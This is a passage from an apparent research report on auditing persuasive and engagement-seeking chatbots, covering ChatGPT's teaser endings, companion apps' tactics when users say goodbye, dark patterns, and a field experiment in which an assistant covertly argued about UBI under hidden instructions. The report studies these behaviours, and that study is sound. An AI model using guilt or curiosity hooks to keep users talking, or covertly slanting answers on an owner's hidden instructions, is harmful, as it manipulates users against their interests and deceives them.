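The teasers seem to have stopped quickly. The researcher got them for the yard question on March 16 but not on March 17. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list an update to GPT-5.3 Instant on March 16 that "reduces teaser-style phrasing". In the entry, OpenAI doesn't give the cause or say whether it changed the model or its instructions. It had adjusted an earlier model's personality through its system prompt in January, so a change to the instructions would not have been unusual.

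It is also unknown whether anyone at OpenAI wanted the teasers. MediaCat UK suggests a commercial motive, since ChatGPT has a huge number of users but most don't use it much. It cites the analyst Benedict Evans, who says 80% of users sent fewer than 1,000 messages in 2025, or under three a day. But a motive doesn't show that OpenAI added the teasers deliberately, because an instruction to be more helpful or proactive could have produced them by accident. One would expect a quick fix whether the company had made a mistake or had run an experiment that annoyed people.

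Even without a system prompt, plain offers of further help ended 6% of answers from Gemini 3 Flash and 71% from GPT-5.4 mini. Two campaigns that gave their chatbots identical instructions could therefore get different turn counts because they used different models.

### What OpenAI says it optimises for

OpenAI denies that it tries to maximise the time people spend in ChatGPT. In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), it says it cares more about "whether you leave the product having done what you came for" than about time or clicks, and that less time in the product is often "a sign it worked". It also announced reminders to take a break during long sessions.

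According to the same post, OpenAI pays attention to whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, as a sign that ChatGPT is useful. Return visits are a better measure of usefulness than minutes spent, but they still measure engagement, since people also return out of habit or because an earlier answer was wrong.

Nine days after the teaser update, OpenAI repeated its position in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), which describes a commitment to optimise replies for the user's benefit and not for revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site". The Model Spec is OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave. The company calls it a target and acknowledges that training can accidentally teach a model to behave otherwise, which it promises to treat as a serious bug. The teasers could have been such an accident or a breach of the commitment. The word "non-beneficial" is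 also open to interpretation, since someone has to judge whether a long conversation benefited the user.

Some of OpenAI's other decisions are consistent with its statements. In March 2026 it promoted GPT-5.4 as getting work done "with less back and forth". After withdrawing an update that had made ChatGPT too flattering, OpenAI wrote in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it was changing how it used feedback to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. Outsiders can't check from these statements which measures OpenAI uses to decide whether an update goes ahead.

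The statements are also of little use to an auditor examining a persuasive chatbot that another organisation has built on OpenAI's models. Under OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a model should follow such a developer's instructions unless a higher-ranking rule conflicts with them. OpenAI also commits in the document not to let anyone use its models for large-scale manipulation. A campaign could presumably tell its chatbot to end every text with a question, but it is less clear whether OpenAI would treat a teaser as manipulation.

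### When users try to leave

Users of companion apps, which offer friendship or romance, often say goodbye before closing them. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) found that users said goodbye in 12–23% of conversations across three sets of logs, and in over half of the longest conversations. They then examined how six popular apps responded to a goodbye. GPT-4o played the user, exchanged four messages with a companion and then said it was leaving. The researchers collected 200 replies from each app.

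In five of the apps, an average of 37% of replies used an emotional tactic to delay the user's exit, such as suggesting that the user was leaving too soon or that the companion would suffer. The rate was 59% for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 27% for Character.ai and 14% for Chai. None of the replies from Flourish, a wellness app run by a company with a legal duty to consider the public benefit, used such a tactic. So companions built on language models don't inevitably behave this way.

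De Freitas and colleagues tested the tactics by having 1,161 Americans chat with a companion chatbot for 15 minutes and then send a prewritten goodbye. The chatbot replied with a neutral farewell or one of five manipulative ones, and participants could leave or stay for up to ten more minutes. The last column of the table comes from a separate experiment in which 1,137 people read such an exchange and rated, from 0 to 100, how likely they would be to stop using the app.

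| Reply to the goodbye | Messages afterwards | Words afterwards | Seconds afterwards | Intention to stop using the app |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0.23 | 2.5 | 16 | 46 |
| "I want to say one more thing" | 3.60 | 17.4 | 98 | 43 |
| Grabs the user's arm | 1.59 | 16.1 | 63 | 74 |
| Demands an answer | 1.46 | 13.8 | 55 | 60 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 0.98 | 10.5 | 43 | 48 |
| "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 0.93 | 9.9 | 42 | 70 |

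The most effective reply hinted at something unsaid, much like ChatGPT's teasers. The researchers report an increase in messages of up to 14-fold, although their averages imply nearly 16-fold. The same reply increased the number of words only sevenfold and the time spent sixfold, because the extra messages were about five words long. A turn count gives "Sure what is it?" the same weight as a thoughtful question.

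Curiosity explained much of the hint's effect, and anger helped explain the extra messages after all five manipulative replies. Guilt and enjoyment had no detectable role. These explanations are less certain than the effects, because the researchers randomised the replies but not the emotions, and participants rated their feelings after the conversation. In a follow-up experiment, though, the hint clearly raised curiosity and left enjoyment unchanged.

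The messages are consistent with this. The researchers coded conversations in which people had written at least once more. Of these people, 75% repeated that they were leaving and 43% were being polite. One participant told the needy companion, "You take care of yourself too".

Complaints probably wouldn't alert a company to the hint, which was the most effective tactic. People recognised it as more manipulative than a neutral farewell, but were no more inclined to leave the app or warn others about it. Pleading and physical restraint, by contrast, caused a strong backlash.

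The experiment may not reflect ordinary use well. Participants were paid, and they said goodbye because the researchers told them to, so many had no particular reason to leave. But they had known the companion for only 15 minutes, and guilt might matter more after months of daily conversation.

Even a very effective reply to a goodbye has a limited effect on the average length of conversations in a log, because most conversations don't include a goodbye. If users say goodbye in 12–23% of conversations and the hint adds 3.4 messages each time, the average conversation grows by 0.4 to 0.8 messages. Counting the messages after a user's first goodbye makes it easy to find this rise, which is easy to miss in the average.

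### A catalogue of manipulative designs

*Dark Patterns in AI Chatbots* (Joshi, Adjagbodjou and Luria, 2026) includes such tactics in a wider list of *dark patterns*, which are design choices that can deceive or manipulate users against their own interests. The researchers compiled the list for the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American digital rights nonprofit. They reviewed existing lists of dark patterns, mostly from websites, games and social media, and identified 37 that could apply to chatbots.

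Joshi and colleagues compare follow-up questions and teasers to infinite scrolling, in which a social media feed never ends. Luria told 404 Media in *New Study Reveals the Manipulative ‘Dark Patterns’ of AI Chatbots*, "Instead of infinite scroll, we get a follow-up action after each prompt". Joshi and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is only partly right, because a feed continues by itself while a chatbot's user has to write something. But replying "yes" takes hardly more effort than scrolling.

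Some design features affect one count but not another. Replika rewards people for logging in on consecutive days, which should increase the number of sessions but needn't make any of them longer. An auditor who looked only at turns per conversation could miss this effect.

The catalogue also includes ChatGPT's break reminder, which shows a large black "Keep chatting" button and a much fainter exit button, unclearly labelled "This was helpful". OpenAI's announcement of the reminder gives no figures on whether it shortens sessions.

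Joshi and colleagues include a pattern in their catalogue whether or not anyone intended it, because a chatbot's behaviour can come from training rather than a designer's decision. This suits an auditor who has to report on effects. But their examples are only illustrations, and they did not measure how common each pattern is or how much harm it does, so the catalogue is more useful as a list of things to look for than as evidence about any particular chatbot.

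### Telling useful turns from induced ones

Joshi and colleagues accept that follow-up suggestions are sometimes helpful. In the heart valve answer, three of the four topics on ChatGPT's list would matter to a patient facing the operation, who might not have thought to ask about survival rates. But the list distracted a journalist who only wanted a definition.

Persuasion can also take several turns for good reasons. A person who doubts a claim about vaccines may have four separate objections, and a chatbot needs at least four turns to answer them all accurately.

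Logs give some evidence of which turns are useful. An auditor can check whether a turn supplied a new and accurate claim, whether the previous reply could easily have included it, and whether the user had already tried to leave. In the invented conversations about the school board, all four of the first voter's turns would pass the first check and none of the second voter's would.

Stronger evidence would come from randomly assigning users to versions of a chatbot that differ only in how replies end, then testing everyone's knowledge. The results might look like this, with invented numbers:

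| Ending | Average turns | Average quiz score (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|
| No offer | 5.0 | 3.0 |
| Plain offer of a related topic | 6.0 | 3.4 |
| Teaser that holds back a fact | 7.5 | 2.9 |

Here the plain offer adds one turn and 0.4 correct answers, while the teaser adds two and a half turns and slightly lowers the score. People who ignored the offer also have to take the quiz, because they never receive the missing fact. The quiz should also cover the topics the chatbot offers to discuss, or the extra turns will look useless even when people learned from them.

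The auditor could also ask users whether they got what they came for and whether they wish they had stopped sooner. People can misjudge how much they learned, but they can better judge whether they meant to stay. Some products already collect similar evidence. ChatGPT's mobile app has a switch for follow-up suggestions, according to TechRadar, and the share of people who turn it off would give a rough idea of how many find the suggestions unwelcome, though it would be an underestimate because most people never change a default setting.

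To establish whether a company meant to prolong conversations, the auditor also needs the chatbot's instructions and the records of how developers chose between versions. For the ChatGPT teasers, the system prompts from before and after March 16 could show whether the instructions changed, and any internal test results could show whether someone chose the earlier wording because it kept people talking.

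## Total use and exposure to persuasion in everyday conversations

An auditor can roughly estimate the total persuasion people received from a campaign's texting assistant by multiplying the number of users by the average number of turns, because the assistant talks about little except its candidate. This doesn't work for a general assistant such as ChatGPT, which people mostly use for things like homework, work and health questions. If its owner secretly told it to promote a policy, it could do so without arousing suspicion only in the few conversations where the policy was relevant.

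### Eight weeks with a covertly persuasive assistant

In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested persuasion in everyday conversations. They built an assistant with web search, a voice mode and other common features, and recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota to use it. After four weeks of ordinary use, they randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups for another eight weeks, in August and September 2026.

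For the 1,422 people in the *stealth* group, the assistant had hidden instructions to argue against their view of universal basic income (UBI), a regular, unconditional payment to everyone. It was supposed to bring up UBI only when the conversation already touched on a related topic, such as jobs, taxes or automation, and to argue its case in one or two sentences, at most once per conversation. A control group of 1,106 used the assistant without these instructions. The remaining 632 also used it without them, but in the final survey they had one conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

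The stealth group had 92,308 conversations, or about 65 each. The assistant mentioned UBI in about 3.4% of them, and four in ten people never came across the topic. People whose assistant favoured UBI had 3.0 conversations that mentioned it on average, compared with 1.8 for people whose assistant opposed it, because arguments in favour were easier to work in naturally.

After five weeks, only a third of the group had encountered the topic, so the researchers gave everyone an economic news story and suggested topics of conversation to make it more likely to come up. They estimate that reaching 60% would otherwise have taken 11 more weeks. Many of the mentions didn't amount to persuasion. By the researchers' count, the average person had 1.2 conversations in which the assistant argued its assigned side.

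| | Eight weeks of stealth | One overt conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Change of opinion (standard deviations) | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| 95% interval | 0.00 to 0.07 | 0.31 to 0.41 |
| Change in support for $1,500 a month (percentage points) | 1 | 21 |
| Median words about UBI in a relevant conversation | 54 | 212 |

The overt conversation changed opinions about ten times as much as the eight weeks of stealth persuasion did. The estimated stealth effect was 1 percentage point, which only just passed the preregistered one-sided test and could easily be due to chance.

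An auditor could have learned almost nothing from total use about who received persuasion. The stealth group sent about as many messages as everyone else (4 fewer per person, with an interval from 14.5 fewer to 6.5 more), but people in the control group had practically no conversations in which the assistant argued against their view of UBI. Within the stealth group, heavier users probably encountered the topic more often. The effect was also larger among those who had used the assistant most before the eight weeks, though most of the differences between subgroups could be due to chance. Total use therefore can't show whether an assistant is persuasive, though it may help to rank the users of one already known to be.

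The rarity of persuasive conversations doesn't fully explain the small effect. The instructions raised the share of people who had at least one persuasive conversation by 51 percentage points. Dividing the 0.034 effect by 0.51 gives about 0.07 standard deviations among the people the instructions reached, still less than a fifth of the overt effect. More exposure didn't seem to increase the effect either. The third of participants whose earlier conversations had offered the most openings for persuasion later had 1.87 persuasive conversations on average, compared with 0.78 in the bottom third, but their opinions changed no more.

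One likely reason is that a sentence or two about UBI in an answer about something else is easy to skim. Another is that the researchers measured the overt effect right after the conversation, while many of the stealth arguments were weeks old by the final survey. Among people whose conversations gave the chatbot an opening to bring up UBI in the 24 hours before that survey, the stealth effect was 0.10. That is consistent with the effect fading over time, but these people may differ from the rest in other ways.

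### Calculating the dose

A better estimate of exposure, or *dose*, multiplies four quantities:

claims absorbed per user = conversations × share on the topic × claims per relevant conversation × share absorbed

A conversation should count as "on the topic" only if the chatbot made its argument, which it doesn't do at every opportunity. In the field experiment, about 18 of each person's conversations contained an opening to bring up universal basic income (UBI), and the assistant mentioned it in about 11% of those.

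Suppose the owner of a general assistant secretly tells it to favour a candidate in the month before an election, while a campaign runs its own chatbot for the same candidate. All the figures in the table are assumptions, though 0.5% is close to the share of Claude conversations in September 2026 that were about elections.

| | General assistant | Campaign chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 1,000,000 | 10,000 |
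| Conversations per user | 30 | 1 |
| Turns per conversation | 5 | 5 |
| Total turns | 150 million | 50,000 |
| Share on the topic | 0.5% | 100% |
| Claims per relevant conversation | 3 | 3 |
| Share absorbed | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Claims absorbed per user | 0.15 | 1 |
| Claims absorbed in total | 150,000 | 10,000 |

The general assistant has 3,000 times as many turns as the campaign's chatbot, but its users absorb only 15 times as many claims in total, and its average user absorbs far fewer. The example overstates the number of claims users absorb from the general assistant because it assumes that every conversation about an election gives the assistant a chance to promote this one candidate.

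The topic share deserves the most attention because it can vary widely, and counting turns more precisely won't correct a topic share that is wrong by a factor of ten. On the platform in the field experiment, 0.04% of conversations were about abortion, 0.3% about immigration and 1.8% about economic problems. At 65 conversations per person in eight weeks, the abortion share comes to about one conversation for every 40 people.

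The number of words people receive also doesn't measure how much their opinions change. In the field experiment, 1.2 persuasive conversations with 54 words each come to about 65 words on UBI per person, roughly 30% of the amount in the overt conversation. If opinion change were proportional to words, the stealth effect would have been about 0.11 standard deviations, three times the effect found. The comparison is rough because it multiplies an average by a median. The researchers also didn't test anyone's knowledge of UBI, so it is unknown how much of the information people absorbed.

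### How often people discuss politics with chatbots

Several publications estimate the share of chatbot conversations that are about politics. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) covers 250,000 American conversations with its chatbot Claude from one week, and Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) covers Election Day. Free Systems' *Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude* uses data that Anthropic released for April and May. Rutgers University's *State of the Prompt* uses 3.4 million ChatGPT conversations that American adults agreed to share. Zu's *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (2026) classifies 4.3 million conversations from public collections.

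| Conversations | What counted | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Claude, April–May 2026 (Free Systems) | Politics as the main topic | About 0.5% |
| Claude, September 2026 (Anthropic) | Elections or voting | 0.51% |
| Claude, September 2026 (Anthropic) | Politics, policy or social issues | 5.75% |
| Claude, Election Day 2026 (Anthropic) | Elections or voting | Over 5% |
| Claude, Election Day 2026 (Anthropic) | Politics, broadly defined | About 10% |
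| Several chatbots, 2023–2025 (Zu) | Public power or governing | 3.9% |
| ChatGPT, July 2025–June 2026 (Rutgers University) | Politics, government or law | 7.8% |

Much of the variation comes from the definitions. In the same week of September, the broad definition gave a share 11 times as large as the narrow one. The broad definitions also include many conversations that are of little use to a persuader. In the Rutgers data, 53% of political conversations were about the person's own taxes, benefits, papers or legal situation, while 43% (3.4% of all conversations) were about society at large. Requests for advice on whom or what to vote for made up 0.01% of the September sample, or about 25 of 250,000 conversations.

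None of these figures describes all chatbot users. Zu warns that the public collections are not representative, and people who agree to share their ChatGPT history may differ from those who don't. An auditor with access to the logs should measure the share directly, using the narrowest definition that fits what the chatbot might be promoting.

The average also hides large differences between users. In Verasight's September 2025 survey, *Few Americans use large language models to get political information*, 53% of American adults said they never used chatbots to learn about politics, while 14% said they did so several times a week. An average of 0.15 absorbed claims could therefore mean that most people absorbed none and a few absorbed several. Those few are probably the people who follow politics most closely, and Velez and colleagues point out that their opinions tend to be the hardest to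 change.

Logs provide little information about the share absorbed, the last quantity in the formula. According to Rutgers University, users reacted to ChatGPT's answers in only 19% of political conversations and asked for evidence in 0.22%. A user who didn't react may have accepted the answer, ignored it or not finished reading it.

### Persuasive techniques in simulated conversations

*Spontaneous Persuasion*, an audit by Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra (2026), found at least one persuasive technique in 7,654 of 7,657 replies from chatbots that had no instructions to persuade, which seems to suggest that nearly all chatbot use involves persuasion. If every reply is persuasive, total use would be a good measure of exposure to persuasion.

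But the audit defined persuasion very broadly. The researchers looked for 40 techniques, including threats, logical appeals, evidence and encouragement. Logical appeals were the most common, appearing in 69% of all replies and 82% of replies to questions from a forum where people ask for simple explanations. Much of what the researchers counted was therefore probably ordinary explaining. They acknowledge that a message containing a technique isn't necessarily persuasive.

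All the users in the study were simulated. The researchers took ten popular posts from each of four Reddit forums, on politics, mental health, marketing and simple explanations, and turned each post into a one-sentence question. A language model then played the user in one of 15 styles, such as arguing, venting or asking for facts. The researchers tested five chatbots this way, each with and without an instruction to persuade, producing 6,000 conversations. Another model labelled the persuasion techniques in them.

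This method can show how chatbots respond to a given question, but not how often people ask it. The researchers chose to start a quarter of the conversations from the politics forum, a share well above any in the table. A simulated user also can't show whether a real one would have read the reply, believed it or remembered it the next day.

The presence of a technique is also a poor proxy because practically every chatbot reply contains one, so it can't distinguish a chatbot that changes minds from one that doesn't. The researchers found techniques in only 63% of Reddit users' comments on the same posts, but they don't appear to have adjusted for length, and a long reply has more room for a technique than a short comment.

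The mix of techniques is more informative. When the researchers told the chatbots to persuade, framing became 18 percentage points more common, while encouraging the user to reflect fell from about 21% of replies to 4%. An auditor who suspects hidden instructions could look for a similar shift between two versions of a chatbot.

### When heavy use could still matter

The field experiment covers only one issue, UBI. Politicians give it little attention, so opinions about it should be easier to change than opinions about abortion or a presidential candidate. The researchers also paid people $4 for each week in which they had at least ten conversations, which probably gave the chatbot more chances to persuade them than ordinary use would. A covert campaign on a more prominent issue might therefore achieve even less.

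On the other hand, the assistant was deliberately subtle. It passed up about nine in ten opportunities to persuade, so a bolder company could have exposed people to much more persuasion. Training a model to persuade, rather than only instructing it to, might also have made each mention more effective. But bolder persuasion is easier to notice. Even with the subtle version, people in the stealth group were slightly more likely than the control group to feel that the assistant was trying to persuade them, and slightly less willing to keep using it.

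Heavy use is more likely to matter when users raise the topic themselves. Health was the main subject of 10% of conversations in the Rutgers data. At that rate, a person with 65 conversations would have six or seven about health. In those, the chatbot could slant its answers to direct questions rather than having to insert an unprompted remark. If it consistently favoured one kind of treatment, frequent users would see the same claims repeatedly.

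A pilot by Velez and colleagues suggests how much opinions shift when people discuss the topic itself. Before the UBI experiment, they paid participants to discuss social media with the assistant, which stressed its mental health benefits to some people and gave others a balanced account. The one-sided version moved opinions by 0.17 standard deviations, about five times the effect of the eight-week UBI experiment. The effect fell to 0.10 after three weeks and had almost disappeared after nine. Frequent conversations on the same topic might keep it from fading, but the pilot didn't test this.

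Elections can also raise the topic share quickly. Conversations about elections or voting were about ten times as common on Election Day as in late September, so an auditor who applied the September share to Election Day would greatly underestimate exposure. Anthropic also reports that people were much more likely to ask Claude for help deciding how to vote on judges and ballot measures than in more prominent contests. A slanted answer could matter more in the less prominent contests, because the voters asking probably know little about them.

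## How to audit what people absorbed

An auditor can find out what users absorbed only by testing some of them. The auditor can use the chat logs to decide what to ask and to test slightly fewer people.

Suppose 10,000 voters have replied to a campaign's chatbot, about as many as did in Wisconsin. The campaign lets an auditor read a sample of the transcripts, contact users, and change the chatbot's settings for new users.

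### Choosing the outcome and listing the claims

The auditor should choose the outcome before looking at any correlations, because some pairs will correlate by chance if there are enough log measures and outcomes. One suitable outcome is the number of accurate facts a user knows the day after the conversation but did not know before it.

Next, the auditor lists the fact-checkable claims in a random sample of transcripts and determines whether each one is accurate and whether it was new to the user. A language model can do most of the listing and a first check of accuracy, with a person checking some of its work against sources other than the campaign's own material. Novelty is harder to determine because few users say what they already knew. The auditor has to test users' knowledge before the conversation, because a fact can feel familiar once someone has heard it, which makes asking afterwards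 unreliable.

The table applies this to an invented voter who asked about a school board candidate. Suppose the chatbot got the cost wrong.

| Claim by the chatbot | Accurate? | Voter's answer before | Voter's answer the next day | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The candidate wants at most 24 pupils per class | Yes | Don't know | 24 | Learned |
| This would cost $3 million a year | No, $5 million | Don't know | $3 million | Misled |
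| A reserve fund would cover two years | Yes | Don't know | Don't know | Not remembered |
| The election is on November 3 | Yes | November 3 | November 3 | Already known |

The claim count is four, but the voter learned one true thing and one false thing. The auditor should report these separately, because subtracting one from the other would give zero, the same score as for a voter who ignored the conversation.

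### Testing before, after and later

The auditor has to write the first quiz without knowing what the chatbot will tell a particular person. This can be done for a campaign's chatbot because it draws on limited material, and earlier transcripts show which claims come up most.

Both quizzes should include some facts that the chatbot never mentions to that user. People can improve on these by looking things up or following the news, so they serve as controls:

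information transfer = (after − before, facts shown) − (after − before, facts not shown)

If correct answers rise from 30% to 58% on the facts shown and from 30% to 36% on facts not shown, the transfer is 28 − 6 = 22 percentage points.

The comparison is fair only if the two sets of questions are equally hard. The auditor can make them equally hard on average by listing ten facts and having the software pick five at random for the chatbot to use with each user. Each question then serves as a control for about half the users. The chatbot should still answer if someone asks directly about one of the other five, and the auditor should never withhold anything a voter needs, such as the date of the election.

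Some users should take the second quiz straight after the conversation, some a day later, as in the experiment by Alavi and colleagues, and some after about a month. Taking a quiz helps people remember the answers, so it is better to assign each user at random to one of these dates than to test everyone three times.

The auditor can also ask users how much they think they learned, but should do so before the second quiz, since a hard quiz might change their answers. The audit should report these answers separately from the quiz scores. In the Harvard physics experiment, perceived learning and quiz scores moved in opposite directions by similar amounts, so averaging them would have made it look as if the teaching method hardly mattered.

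### Randomising length and turns separately

Quizzes show how much users learned but not whether longer replies or extra turns helped. To find out, the auditor can randomly give each new user one of two limits on response length and, independently, one of two limits on turns. The results might look like this, with invented averages for the number of new facts learned:

| | Up to 60 words per reply | Up to 200 words per reply |
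|---|---|---|
| Up to 3 turns | 1.0 | 1.6 |
| Up to 8 turns | 1.8 | 2.0 |

Here the longer replies add 0.4 facts on average and the extra turns add 0.6. Longer replies help more when the conversation is short. Total words would be a poor guide to learning, since people who got eight short replies, with at most 480 words in total, learned more than people who got three long ones, with at most 600.

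A turn limit affects only people who would otherwise exceed it. If 30% of users would go past three turns, and stopping them there reduces what they learn by an average of half a fact, the average for the whole group falls by only 0.15 facts. The auditor should still compare everyone assigned to each limit, not just the users who reached it.

The speed of the replies should stay the same, unlike in the experiment with elite debaters. The auditor should also count the claims in each group, since shorter replies may contain fewer. To test padding alone, the auditor would have to tell the chatbot to make the same claims at both lengths.

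### Combining a large log with a small number of tests

Testing all 10,000 users would be expensive. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues developed a method for such cases, which they describe in *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023). The auditor predicts a quiz score for everyone from the log, then uses real scores from a random subsample to correct the predictions:

estimate = mean of f(x) over all users + mean of (y − f(x)) over tested users

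Here x stands for a user's log measures, such as turns and total words, f(x) is the score predicted from them, and y is the real score. Suppose the predictions average 2.6 out of 5 for all 10,000 users. For the 400 tested users, the predictions average 2.7 but the real scores average 2.1, so the predictions are 0.6 too high. Subtracting 0.6 from 2.6 gives an estimate of 2.0 for all users. This is slightly below the tested users' average because, judging by their logs, they were slightly better informed than the rest.

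The correction works even if the predictions are bad, and turn count doesn't have to meet the Prentice criterion. But *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data* (2025) requires that the tested users come from the same population as everyone else, and that the predictor not be fitted to the same scores that correct it. If tests are scarce, the auditor can split the tested users into, say, five groups, and use each group's scores to correct a predictor fitted to the other four. Zrnic (2023), in *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference*, reports that a method of this kind gives more precise results than setting some of the tests aside for fitting.

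How many tests the log saves depends on ρ, the correlation between predicted and real scores. If scores have a variance of σ², the average of n tests has a variance of σ²/n. A well-fitted prediction accounts for a share ρ² of the variation between users, so only the rest adds uncertainty to the correction. With a large log, the average prediction is almost exact, which leaves:

variance of the estimate ≈ (1 − ρ²) · σ² / n

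Getting the same precision therefore takes only (1 − ρ²) times as many tests. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) gives the same rule of thumb.

| Correlation with quiz scores | Tests saved | Tests needed instead of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 4% | 960 |
| 0.3 | 9% | 910 |
| 0.5 | 25% | 750 |
| 0.9 | 81% | 190 |

A proxy with a correlation of 0.9 would be very valuable, but nothing in the research on chatbots suggests that turn or word counts come close. At 0.3, the 9% saving may not justify the work of building the predictor. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026), which applies the method to AI models that grade text, recommends aiming for a ρ² of at least 0.4, or a correlation of about 0.63.

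*PPI++* (2023) warns that careless use of a weak proxy can increase the number of tests needed. Suppose the predictions vary as much as the real scores but correlate with them at only 0.3. The variance of y − f(x) is then 1 + 1 − 2 × 0.3, or 1.4 times that of the scores, so the auditor would need 40% more tests than without the log. Multiplying every prediction by a number λ, here 0.3, reduces the variance to 0.91 times that of the scores. According to *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026), the right λ guarantees that the estimate is at least as precise as one from the tests alone.

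*Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) describes a real case in which an AI model's preferences correlated only weakly with people's, and even the version with λ helped only marginally. A method that identified where the model tended to agree with people did better. An auditor might likewise use turn count only for the kind of user whose learning it predicts, such as the reflective users in the study by Furniturewala and colleagues.

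### How many people to test

Before relying on a log measure, the auditor needs to know whether it correlates with quiz scores at all. For an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.2 at the usual 5% significance level, the required number of people is:

n = ((1.96 + 0.84) / atanh(0.2))² + 3 ≈ 194

The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance. The atanh function converts the correlation to a scale where its margin of error depends only on the number of people.

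| True correlation | People for an 80% chance | People for a 90% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 783 | 1,047 |
| 0.2 | 194 | 259 |
| 0.3 | 85 | 113 |

These numbers are minimums. If half of the variation in quiz scores is random error, a correlation of 0.2 with what people really know appears as only 0.14 (0.2 times the square root of 0.5), and the auditor needs about 390 people instead of 194. If one in ten invited users takes the quiz, the auditor must invite about 3,900 people to get 390 completed quizzes.

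A study can detect a correlation without measuring it precisely. If 194 people show a correlation of 0.2, the 95% interval runs from 0.06 to 0.33, so using the log could reduce the number of tests needed by anywhere from almost nothing to 11%. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) warns that overestimating this relationship in a pilot leads to too few human reviews, and the same applies to quizzes. If a pilot finds a correlation of 0.5 but the true value is 0.3, an auditor who wants the precision of 1,000 tests will plan 750 and get the precision of about 820.

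The experiment with limits on length and turns needs more people. Detecting an effect of 0.2 standard deviations for either limit takes about 790 people across the four groups. Everyone counts towards both comparisons, so testing turns as well as length requires no extra people. But detecting a difference of the same size in how length affects people at different numbers of turns takes about four times as many.

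### What the log can rule out

Without testing anyone, an auditor can use the chat logs to measure how often the chatbot made false claims and what share of conversations were on the topic. That share is the most important figure in the dose calculation for a general assistant. If the chatbot never mentioned a fact, the auditor can also conclude that users didn't learn it from the chatbot.

The time a user takes to answer also limits how much they can have read. *How many words do we read per minute?* (Brysbaert, 2019) combined 190 studies with 18,573 participants and estimated that adults silently read English non-fiction at an average of 238 words per minute. At that speed, a 294-word reply, the average length in the experiment with elite debaters, takes 74 seconds to read. A user who answers after 20 seconds has had time to read about 79 words, or fewer after allowing for typing, so they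 probably haven't read the whole reply.

Differences in reading speed hardly affect that example. Education Progress' *Does reading speed matter?* puts most adults between 175 and 300 words per minute, so the 294-word reply would take them between 59 and 101 seconds. Finishing it in 20 seconds would require 882 words per minute. The same source gives about 800 as the limit for reading with comprehension in a laboratory, where words appear one after another in the same spot.

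A quick answer doesn't show which words the user read. Brysbaert found no evidence that people have different reading "gears" other than reading and scanning. Someone who goes much faster than normal is therefore probably scanning, and may still find the one sentence that matters, especially if the chatbot has put it in bold.

Slow responses are even less informative, because a user who takes three minutes to respond may have read every word or been doing something else. The auditor can therefore use response times to rule out careful reading but not to confirm it. Response times also can't show whether the user read the chatbot's last reply, because no user message follows it, and in a one-turn conversation that is the only reply. In a text-message campaign, the log may record when a message arrived but not when the person opened it.

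The same arithmetic can show that participants had time to read everything. An unconstrained AI in the debaters' experiment wrote about 1,900 words per conversation, which takes eight minutes to read. The median conversation lasted 14 minutes, so a typical participant could have read every word and had about six minutes left to think and type. If participants forgot most of the claims, lack of reading time probably wasn't the main reason.

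### Objections to testing users

Taking a quiz before a conversation can change what people learn from it. People who answer questions about class sizes may then ask the chatbot about class sizes and remember the answer better. The auditor can measure this effect by randomly choosing half of the users to skip the first quiz. If both halves do equally well on the second quiz, the first probably made little difference. The auditor should not announce the second quiz, so that people don't take notes, but should tell them that someone may contact them again.

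Relying on volunteers is a more serious problem because the corrected estimate assumes that the tested users are a random sample. Suppose 10% of those invited take the quiz and average 3.0 out of 5, while the rest would have averaged 2.0. The true average is 2.1. If the log partly reflects this difference, the scores predicted from it might average 2.4 for the volunteers and 2.2 for everyone. The corrected estimate is then 2.2 + (3.0 − 2.4), or 2.8, which is still 0.7 points too high. The volunteers' uncorrected average is 0.9 points too high.

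Paying people to take the quiz would help raise the response rate, as would offering a larger reward to a random sample of those who first refused. The auditor should also report how wrong the result could be. Suppose the people tested average 3.0 out of 5. If they are 10% of the group, the true average could be anywhere from 0.3 to 4.8, depending on whether everyone else would have scored 0 or 5. If they are 70%, the range is 2.1 to 3.6. These are extreme cases, but they show why a high response rate can matter more than sending more invitations.

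Comparisons between the randomised limits are safer, because volunteers in one group should resemble those in another unless a limit affects who takes the quiz. For example, people whose conversation ended abruptly may be too annoyed to answer.

Paying each of the 790 people in the experiment with limits $10 for two quizzes would cost $7,900, plus the time of whoever writes the questions and checks the facts. That is a modest sum for an organisation that can text a million voters, though possibly not for a small nonprofit. An auditor with less money could test one important claim properly instead of many badly.

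People tell chatbots about their health, money and politics, so privacy limits what the auditor should read. The corrected estimate requires only a few numbers about each untested user. The operator can run the auditor's script on its own servers and hand over turn counts, word counts and response times without any text. The auditor then reads transcripts only from people who consent. People who consent may differ from those who refuse, so the auditor should compare the two groups' counts.

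### Who had access in late 2026

The organisation running a persuasive chatbot is usually best placed to do such an audit, because it has the conversations and can contact the users. Outsiders had much less access in late 2026, even at companies that had recently given evaluators access.

Outside testers could typically use a model but not see its users' conversations. When the nonprofit METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it received access through an API, a connection that lets other software use the model. METR worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI had to approve its post about the results. Testers with API access can build a persuasive chatbot and test it on paid volunteers, as academic researchers have done, but those tests don't measure what the company's own users learned.

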